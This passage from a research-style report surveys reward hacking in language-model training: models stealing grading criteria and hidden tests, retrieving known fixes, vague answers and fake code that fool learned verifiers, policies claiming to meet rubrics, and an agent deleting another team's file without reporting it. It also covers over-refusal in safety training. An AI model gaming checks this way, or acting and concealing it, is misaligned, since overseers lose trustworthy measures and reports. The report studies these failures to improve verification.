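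METR's evaluations in 2026 found more elaborate cheating. Its Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode. The model tried various complicated ways to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. In June, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate the length of jobs a model can complete. On one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup, and that METR did not regard the results as a robust measure of what the model could do.

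The same month, Cursor published an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known fix rather than working one out. This is far above the 4.3% of training attempts in which Qwen-Turbo fetched a fix, but the comparison is unfair to Claude because Cursor counted only successes and the two teams used different tasks and criteria. Cursor's result is closer to the Qwen team's result for the policy trained without a deterrent, which used a shortcut in more than half of its successes on SWE-bench Verified.

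Cursor sells coding models, so it gains when a competitor's score looks inflated. It also relied on one model to judge another's intentions. Even so, the finding matters for interpreting published scores, since a benchmark built from public repairs can measure how well a model searches as much as how well it programs. The finding is weak evidence about the reward Anthropic used, because Cursor saw only the finished model.

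### Rates for the newest models

Reports in December 2026 suggested that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat much less than their rivals. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives more of the results and explains that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at each variant.

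| Model | Developer | Average share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
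| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The best models score too close together to rank reliably, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for these public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

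The fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is better evidence of progress than a comparison with METR's or Cursor's figures, because both models took the same test. Gray Swan's idea of cheating covers more than exploiting test suites. In one scenario, Faisal reports, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A model could behave well in such situations and still overfit to visible tests when asked to fix a bug.

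Other tests of recent models give much higher rates. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in November with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, though some may have taken the statement as permission. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing another agent's cheat, and the share that cheated reached 94% when the cheat they saw had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, only 2% of those with no cheating neighbour cheated.

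A model's measured cheating rate therefore depends heavily on the instructions and on what the agent has already seen. Researchers also disagree on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models, but on SpecBench, a May 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks, more capable models cheated less. Rogero also cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks began cheating again on harder versions, so a low rate may partly mean that the tasks were easy for the model.

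The low rates also do not show what happened during training. OpenAI and Anthropic may have repaired the faulty tests in their training tasks, leaving their policies less to exploit. They may instead have penalized the cheating they could detect, or trained the models separately to behave honestly, without making the tests harder to fool. The finished models might also recognize that they are being tested, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models sometimes state this outright. Outsiders could distinguish these explanations with records like those the Qwen team published, which show how often rewarded attempts used a shortcut as training progressed.

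## Learned models inside rewards that are called verifiable

A test suite runs as ordinary code, so a policy can exploit gaps in the tests but has no judge to mislead. Many other rewards that developers call verifiable rely on a neural network, which may compare the policy's answer with an answer key, read the messages an agent sends, or estimate whether code would pass its tests without the tests being run. Other networks write or select the tasks the policy trains on but never see its work.

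DeepSeek combined rules with a learned reward model before DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward system that used fixed rules wherever possible, because rules resist manipulation. When the reference answer was free-form text, a reward model checked whether the policy's response matched it. The same model also scored creative writing, which has no reference answer, so it served as both a verifier and a preference model.

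### From matching text to predicting test results

Verifiers differ in how much of the verdict comes from a learned model:

| Check | What it receives | What it returns | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The final answer and the reference, as text | 1 if they are identical, otherwise 0 | Rejects right answers in another form |
| Symbolic comparison | Both answers, as mathematical expressions | 1 if they are equal, sometimes within a tolerance | Rejects answers it cannot interpret |
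| Mixed check of an agent's actions | The agent's actions and a list of the correct ones | Pass or fail, with a model comparing only the free text | Rejects a few correct runs, though a policy can learn to write wrong text that it accepts |
| Model-based answer matching | The question, the reference and the policy's answer or whole response | Yes or no, or a score between 0 and 1 | Varies: some models accept too much, others reject too much |
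| Predicted test result | The task and the record of a coding agent's work | A predicted pass or fail, or a score | Approves failed work |

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses several of these and calls them all verifiers. It uses exact match for one set of general-knowledge questions, the program Math-Verify for maths and test cases for code. For trivia, science and medicine, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters compares the answer with the reference.

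Mechanical answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in maths, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers recognize only 86% to 93% of right answers on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. The most common reason for rejecting these was that they differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. Across four set-ups, widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Checkers can also accept wrong answers. One accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

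### Models that compare answers

A checker can reject a correct answer, which then gets no reward, and developers use language models as checkers largely to avoid this. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives this reason for having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an earlier 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, score responses against a reference answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) used the same model and a 7-billion-parameter checker trained for the purpose to extend RLVR to more subjects.

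A strong model can be much better than rules at checking answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) built a test from cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about an answer. Math-Verify was right in only 5.95% of them, and o3 was right in nearly all the rest. The test left out cases where the two agreed, so it was bound to make Math-Verify look bad. In training, a strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to check. For competition problems with numerical answers, the choice of verifier seemed to matter little.

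Weaker models make many more mistakes. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) collected about 4,000 university-level questions in maths, physics, chemistry and biology. A reasoning model answered them, experts marked the answers, and the checkers then judged each response given the question and a reference answer. xVerify-9B-C, a model trained to compare answers, agreed with the experts on about 91% of responses, but in maths it accepted only 54% to 65% of the right answers, depending on how long a verdict it could write. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, accepted 92% of the right maths answers when limited to a short verdict, but agreed with the experts on only 83.5% of responses overall. Judging from its scores, it accepted roughly a quarter of all wrong answers, compared with a few percent for xVerify-9B-C.

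The same model can do far better on other material. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested six small checkers on 1,000 of a policy's own responses, half of them right. The checkers' balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on right and wrong responses, ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 98.7%. Gupta and Joshi cite worse results from a set of 500 maths problems, where one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Another learned checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A developer therefore can't assume a published error rate will hold for a new set of tasks.

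Many developers check answers with rules first and use a model only when the rules find no match. *SearchArt* (2026), on training agents to search for information, describes this order, with the model handling cases such as paraphrases, alternative names for the same thing and answers in another language. Because rules rarely find a match for wrong answers, the model can end up judging nearly all of them.

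Suppose a policy gets 60 of 100 maths answers right and the rules recognize 54 of them. The other 46 answers, 40 of them wrong, go to the learned model. If it accepts a quarter of the wrong answers, 10 wrong answers earn full reward. Without the learned model, no wrong answers would earn reward, but 6 right answers would earn nothing.

A policy can also learn what a checker will wrongly accept. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Qwen2.5-72B accepted replies made up of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 66.8% of the time on average, while GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. The Qwen team used the same Qwen model to score answers for Qwen3, although the team's prompt may have been harder to exploit.

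*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), on two models that handle images and text, reports that after more than 500 training iterations in pilot experiments, the policy learned to give answers too vague to be wrong. Asked to count something, it answered "a correct number between 0 and 10". Asked for a speed in a relativity problem, it answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some of the language models checking the answers gave these replies high rewards.

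A weak verifier in one subject can also harm a model's performance in others. In another GLM run, the developers had carefully tuned the verifier for science and maths but not the one for questions about several images. The policy found shortcuts that the weaker verifier accepted. After step 150, the science and maths reward stopped improving, and test scores in those subjects dropped sharply.

The GLM developers responded by building a separate checker for each type of task, since "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in maths but not when a model is copying text from an image. They also made the policy mark its final answer and compared only the marked text with the reference, because a language model they had tried using to find the answer often picked out the wrong part of the response. This also gives the policy fewer ways to influence the checker. *Aligning Language Models with Selective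 Prediction* takes a similar precaution by not showing its judge the policy's reasoning.

### An agent that exploited a mixed verifier

An agent's actions usually include text that a program can't check by exact matching. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta that tests agents on a simulated phone with apps for email, calendars, shopping and other tasks. For each task, annotators listed the actions needed to change something, such as replying to a particular email. The agent can read freely, but the verifier compares every change it makes with the list. Ordinary code checks the order and timing of the actions and details that must be exact, such as which email the agent answered. The language model Llama 3.3 70B judges whether free text, such as the body of the email, is equivalent to the annotators' version.

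The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 test runs. It accepted 95% of the correct runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A language model judging whole runs by itself agreed with the labels on 72%, and 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. Most of the verifier's precision therefore came from its structure and exact checks.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the policy exploited it in search tasks, such as working out which city most of the user's friends live in. The only action to verify in these tasks is the agent's final message, so the exact checks covered little and the reward depended mainly on the language model's reading of the text. The policy learned to fill its messages with text that looked like increasingly complex code, and the language model accepted wrong answers.

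The researchers then added a check on the style of the text to every task and saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. A language model performs the new check, so the verifier remained partly learned. The researchers could not necessarily have predicted the reward hacking from the 99% figure, because a fixed set of runs contains an exploit only if some agent has already found it.

### Predicting test results without running them

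Tests take a lot of work to build and a lot of compute to run, and they return a single pass or fail at the end of a long attempt. Some researchers therefore train models to judge a coding agent's work without running tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) introduces one such reward model. Reinforcement learning with this model produced a policy that solved 3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than a policy trained with tests alone.

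Telling good attempts from bad ones is difficult, though. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the record of a coding attempt, explain what went right or wrong, and predict whether the result would pass its tests. Before training, the model predicted that almost every attempt would pass and identified only 51 of 14,704 failures. Training raised its accuracy from 57% to 78% on about 43,000 attempts, but approving every attempt would have scored 66%. The trained model still missed 36% of the failures. Hu and Chong leave its use as a reward for future work, and a policy trained against it would have many wrongly approved failures to learn from.

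Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, scored coding attempts before they were finished. A strong model first compared earlier successful and failed attempts at each task and wrote criteria for telling them apart. During training, the policy worked for a fixed number of turns, and a judge scored its progress against the criteria. The judge's ranking of pairs of attempts matched the test results only about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the trained policies solved an average of 51.6% of held-out tasks, compared with 49.7% for policies trained with tests on completed attempts, and used 52.7% fewer tokens.

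This result suggests that a reward can be useful even when it disagrees with the tests quite often, perhaps because it gives credit for sensible steps in failed attempts. It doesn't show that a learned judge can work without tests, because the criteria came from earlier test results. It is less clear whether the reward would stay useful in a much longer run, since the policy would have more time to learn what the judge scores highly.

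### Models that write and choose the tasks

An entirely mechanical check can still depend on a model used earlier in the process. For example, the Qwen team uses an AI judge to remove coding tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. According to *The Verification Horizon*, the judge receives the instruction, the tests, a working copy of the project and sometimes the correct repair. It explores the files and runs commands, usually for a few dozen turns, before giving its verdict. It assesses each task several times, and the majority verdict counts.

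The team compared these verdicts with human labels using F1, a score that combines precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). The judge's best F1 was about 95% for clarity but only 81% for whether the tests matched the instruction. In the set-up that reached 81%, precision was 76%, so about a quarter of the tasks the judge approved had tests that didn't match. Filtering still helped, as policies trained on the selected tasks did better on two of three coding benchmarks and about as well on the third.

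A policy cannot mislead this judge, because the judge is used only before training starts. But the judge's mistakes remain as faulty tests, which score the policy each time it trains on those tasks.

Other developers use filters in the same way. *D3-Gym* (2026), a set of data analysis tasks, uses GPT-5.2 to decide which outputs are good enough to include. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 48 of 52 outputs and rejected the other four, which the human accepted. It accepted none of the 21 outputs that the human rejected, but a judge that wrongly accepts one bad output in ten would do the same about one time in nine. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, a description of an agent trained to do research, reports that the company generated training questions artificially and filtered out ambiguous, trivial and incorrect ones.

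Models also write tasks and tests. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained a model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. One model repeatedly rewrote the hidden instructions until another model obeyed them, and Nvidia used only the attacks that worked. The reward is mechanical, since a record of the trained model's actions shows whether it did what the attacker asked. But the training covers only attacks that one model could write and another would follow.

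Tests written by models are often faulty. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct fix. Even a formal proof checker can depend on a model. In one system, a model translated each answer into formal mathematics before the checker examined a proof of it, and only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right. The checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the translation matches the original question.

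### How much still depends on a learned judge

At one extreme, DeepSeek's R1-Zero run computed rewards only with programs that matched answers, ran tests and checked formatting. At the other, the GLM reward system covers 12 kinds of task, and 10 of them can use a language model to judge answers. In maths the model may judge answers that aren't numbers, and in physics it judges answers with units. The other two tasks, copying text from images and locating objects in them, use only rules. The GLM models handle images, and a developer training on text would probably need fewer learned checks.

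Developers can largely do without a learned judge when training on maths with numerical answers and code with tests, but the published recipes commonly use one for search, science, documents and agents' messages. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than predicting what people will like, because the reference limits what should count as right. But the vague GLM answers and the Gaia2 exploit show that policies can still learn to mislead a model making this comparison.

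The label "verifiable" doesn't show which kind of check a developer used. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* applies it to a language model that compares answers with a reference. The Qwen3 report calls the same arrangement a model-based reward and separates it from rule-based rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company StepFun, puts search answers scored by a language model in a separate category for agents. Nvidia uses "RLVR" for a single training stage that covers maths and code but also chat and safety. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes combining verifiable rewards with scores that a model gives its own outputs using rubrics.

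Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of "verifiable" rewards a learned model decided. A list like GLM's shows where a model can be used, but the share also depends on how many tasks of each kind the developer trained on and how often the rules found a match. The share also changes during training. If the policy in the earlier example improved from 60 right answers to 90, the rules would match 81 and the number sent to the model would fall from 46 to 19. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published even the split between verifiers and reward models, so the share decided by learned models within their verifiable training is unknown. It is also unknown how often their checkers accept wrong answers from the policies they are training, which matters more than the checkers' accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

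## What happens when a model is trained against a rubric judge

Medical advice, essays and web pages have no answer key for a language model to check against. For these, developers increasingly write a rubric for each prompt, listing what a good answer should contain, and train the policy against a judge that grades its answers using the rubric.

### How a rubric becomes a score

RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models, includes a rubric for the question "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?" *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces three of its criteria. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature and isn't always 7, 9 points for mentioning that water absorbs heat when it splits into ions, and 4 points for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. A judge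 marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. If these three were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and last would earn 14/23, or 0.61.

A rubric can also list faults. Wang and colleagues subtract points when the judge finds one, which can push the reward below zero. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead award the points to answers that avoid the fault, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

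Unlike an answer key, which specifies the whole answer, a rubric specifies only the points on its list. An answer can therefore earn full marks even if it is three times too long or wrong about something the rubric's writer didn't think of.

### DeepSeek-V4 as its own judge

DeepSeek used a separate reward model for the last stage of R1 but dropped it for its 2026 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, rules and test cases still score the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, DeepSeek prepared training data with rubrics and used a generative reward model to judge the policy's answers. The policy itself serves as that reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek doesn't explain how it rewards good judging, but it mentions a small, diverse set of human annotations, so it presumably rewards verdicts that match them.

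A policy that judges its own outputs uses its current reasoning ability to score them, whereas a separate judge stays the same as the policy improves. This fits the Qwen team's argument that verifiers must keep pace with the policy. DeepSeek claims that self-judging produces "highly robust scoring".

The evidence for that claim is thin. In its account of the method, DeepSeek doesn't say how often the judge is right or compare the run with one that kept a conventional reward model. It reports the finished model's quality instead. In paired comparisons of everyday Chinese writing, V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro 62.7% of the time and lost 34.1%. In blind human comparisons on 30 Chinese office tasks, it matched or beat Claude Opus 4.6 63% of the time. But pretraining, example responses and imitation of more than ten specialist models also shaped these results, and they don't show whether the judge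 would remain reliable in a longer run.

When a policy judges its own answers, it may also miss errors that come from its own blind spots. If it has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it can write this in an answer and then mark the answer correct, unless the rubric specifies that the drug is unsafe. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that raised a related concern, that the gains a model makes when it grades itself against a rubric may not carry over to stronger judges.

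### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI applied the basic design of Gao and colleagues' experiments to rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, mostly with rubrics from RubricHub. Each run used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt and a KL penalty of 0.01.

A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, took the place of a gold reward model. The panel graded the same answers against the same rubrics as the training judge, and a criterion counted as met only if all three models agreed. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward must therefore come from differences in how the judges graded.

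The researchers chose two training judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one, agreed on 92.1% in both subjects but cost much more to run. The weak judge tended to be lenient. In science, it credited a criterion that the panel rejected in 19.8% of its verdicts, and rejected one that the panel credited in 4.4%.

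To measure exploitation, the researchers compared the policy's answers to 300 test prompts at checkpoints 25 steps apart. At each checkpoint, they identified the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

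Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The increase under the weak judge may overstate how much the policy learned to fool it. Once real improvement stops, many newly credited criteria will be ones where the verdict simply flips between checkpoints, and a lenient judge will wrongly credit many of those even if the policy hasn't learned to fool it.

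The researchers used language models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the judge's mistake. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes hardly differed between judges or during training. The policy seems to have written more of the kinds of answers the judge already overrated, rather than finding new ways to exploit it.

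### The shape of the curve

Under the weak judge, the training reward ended every run at or near its peak, but the panel's reward did not. The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | Panel reward, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
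| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

This resembles the reward model curve, but the downturn is mild. By step 450, the weak-judge policy had lost about a seventh of its gain in panel reward and a fifth of its gain on HealthBench, but it still scored far higher than the untrained model on both. In science, the panel reward rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and then roughly levelled off. The researchers plotted rewards against training steps, not KL divergence, so Gao and colleagues' formulas can't be checked against these runs.

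With a stronger judge, quality peaked later and higher, much as it does with a larger reward model. The policy trained against the strong judge stayed near its peak until the end, but the run was too short to show whether quality would have fallen later. Policy size had little effect on exploitation. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again rose by about 25 points, although the larger policies received higher scores from the panel.

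Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, collected its answers, and calculated how much less likely the same policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubrics without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak. A developer could use it in place of a fixed limit like R1's 400 steps.

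In the same test, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 on medical prompts when its instructions included the rubric. That is about twice the best score that training achieved without the rubric in the instructions.

The panel is an imperfect gold reward. The researchers compared its members and the two judges with medical experts on a separate set of marked answers, using macro-F1 (100 is perfect agreement). The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its apparent mistakes may be the panel's.

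### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward bad answers if the rubric omits something important. To check for this, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's answers. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

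The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric. Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89. The decline was roughly twice as large with the weak judge, so using a better judge reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

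The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of safety-disclaimer criteria they met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational.

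Mahmoud and colleagues' finding also depends on the instructions they gave the judges for scoring without the rubric. The judges were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. In *EAT YOUR PRECISION*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one of their own policies under these instructions and under another research team's. It beat the untrained model on 20.7% of medical prompts under the first and 88.6% under the second. They did not run the second test on a policy trained on the standard rubric reward, so it remains unclear whether that policy would still have lost.

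### Longer code and empty claims

The Qwen team ran into a cruder exploit while training models to build web pages. *The Verification Horizon* describes a static judge that scored screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items, covering areas such as function, content and layout. Across 671 tasks, the judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for reinforcement learning, which compares one policy's answers to the same prompt.

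When the team trained policies against static judges, the policies wrote increasingly long CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls how a page looks and behaves, because the judges gave longer code higher scores. The team then built a judge that operates the page. One model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, and a program performs them in a real browser. Another model scores a recording of the actions against the rubric. Policies trained against this judge scored higher on test tasks, and their output stayed about the same length.

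The Qwen team's explanation is that the new reward depends on how the page behaves, not on how its code looks. But the judge still receives the source code, so the policy might learn to raise its score by changing how the code looks. The team also optimized against the judge much more lightly, using it to choose the best of four pages as training examples. This raised one model's score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

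Wang and colleagues found that a policy could earn a perfect score by claiming to meet the rubric. They first trained the policy on examples from a larger model that could see the rubric and had instructions to maximize the score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on science questions, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Asked for a derivation in statistical physics, the policy wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words and met the rubric criteria. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it a perfect score. Another policy wrote out actual formulas and scored 0.648.

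The researchers then had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, ignoring such claims and quoting the passage that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The original judge had also given full marks to all eight answers on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric scores gave GRPO no basis for choosing which of those answers to reinforce.

In a second run, the larger model had instructions to write complete answers but none to maximize its score. It learned to write outlines instead. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote notes such as "Provide a quantitative example" without providing one, and earned 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a rule that looked for such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers, though some of those may have been legitimate advice.

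Preparing the policy differently largely prevented both exploits. It wrote its own answers and learned to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model that could see the rubric, then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, the keyword search flagged 1.7% of its answers, and stricter marking lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other policy may have picked up from its examples a habit of claiming success, which reinforcement learning then strengthened.

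The second marking shows that Qwen3-32B could spot empty claims when told to look for them. But the researchers used the stricter instructions only to mark finished answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy trained against the stricter judge would find a new way around it.

### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues argue that a standard rubric reward measures only recall, the share of the desired content that an answer includes. In October 2026 they proposed FORK, a reward that also measures precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are necessary and correct.

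A judge first matches each sentence to the criteria it helps meet. Each criterion has one unit of credit, which its matching sentences share equally, so repeating a point adds no credit. Sentences with enough credit count as necessary, and the judge separately checks whether each sentence is true. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low.

Suppose an answer has ten sentences, four of them necessary and correct, and meets 60% of the rubric by weight. Its standard reward is 0.6 and its new reward is 0.48. If the policy pads the answer to twenty sentences, five of them necessary and correct, and it now meets 70% of the rubric, the standard reward rises to 0.7 but the new reward falls to 0.37.

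Ryu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model as Mahmoud and colleagues, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge. The win rate below is how often GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the untrained model on medical prompts when judging without the rubric.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
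| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria, necessity and correctness | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric with more weight on avoiding faults | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Overall preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK, equal weight on precision and recall | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

In science, a version of FORK with slightly more weight on recall raised the win rate from 38.6% to 61.5%, while recall fell by only a point. On HealthBench, the equal-weight version won 74.1% of comparisons, while the standard reward won 7.1%.

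Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested reweighting the rubric or adding negative criteria. Ryu and colleagues tried similar changes, which barely helped, probably because one or two extra criteria in a long list have little effect on the score. Changing how they calculated the score helped a great deal.

The overall preference reward did almost as well on win rate, though its policy covered less of the rubric. That reward has an advantage in this test because it trains the policy for nearly the same comparison that the test makes. On a sample of 40 answers, the FORK judge's verdicts on whether a sentence was necessary correlated only moderately (0.53) with those of stronger models, so a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit the judge's errors.

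### Whether a rubric judge is a reward model by another name

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Rubric System* that rubrics are better than conventional reward models, which reduce many human preferences to one opaque number and can learn shortcuts that a policy exploits. In their system, an ordinary language model follows a written guide to produce criteria for each pair of answers. Developers who find a failure can edit the guide without retraining the judge. They report that the system scored higher than conventional reward models on four benchmarks, and that training policies with it produced consistent gains.

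Their system also shows how similar rubric judges and reward models can be. To improve the guide, they had a model add, delete and modify criteria, and kept the versions that made the judge's verdicts best match human choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers. Developers also fit reward models to human choices, but they adjust network weights instead of English text.

Breaking a judgment into criteria doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. Ryu and colleagues compared five possible judges with stronger models, using only 40 answers. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.85 for overall preference, but between 0.59 and 0.74 for whether an answer met individual criteria.

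Being able to inspect the criteria is a real advantage. The single score from R1's reward model could not show DeepSeek which features of a reply earned the reward. With rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues could trace tens of thousands of wrong credits to particular criteria, and Wang and colleagues could require a quotation for each point. The evidence that these advantages make a judge safe to optimize against is much weaker. The Qwen team's browser judge and FORK both held up better in training than the rewards they replaced, but the published results don't show how either would fare in a much longer run.

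Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge medical run lasted 475 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and its panel reward had stopped improving by about step 250. With a weak judge, rubric training seems to need runs as short as those for preference training.

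## How written rules replace preference rewards in safety training

Safety training teaches a model how to handle requests that could lead to harm. Developers began using written rules for it several years before rubric judges became common for essays and medical advice. A model can fail by helping with a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one (over-refusal), and training on ordinary preference labels balanced these two risks badly.

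### What went wrong with human safety labels

Anthropic first trained an assistant to be harmless using the choices of crowdworkers, who compared replies to provocative prompts. The workers rewarded evasive replies, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explain in *Constitutional AI*. The assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation.

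*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes similar trouble at OpenAI, where annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other regions. Annotators fall back on their own judgment like this when the instructions are incomplete. Labels also go out of date when a developer changes its policy, and replacing them is slow and expensive.

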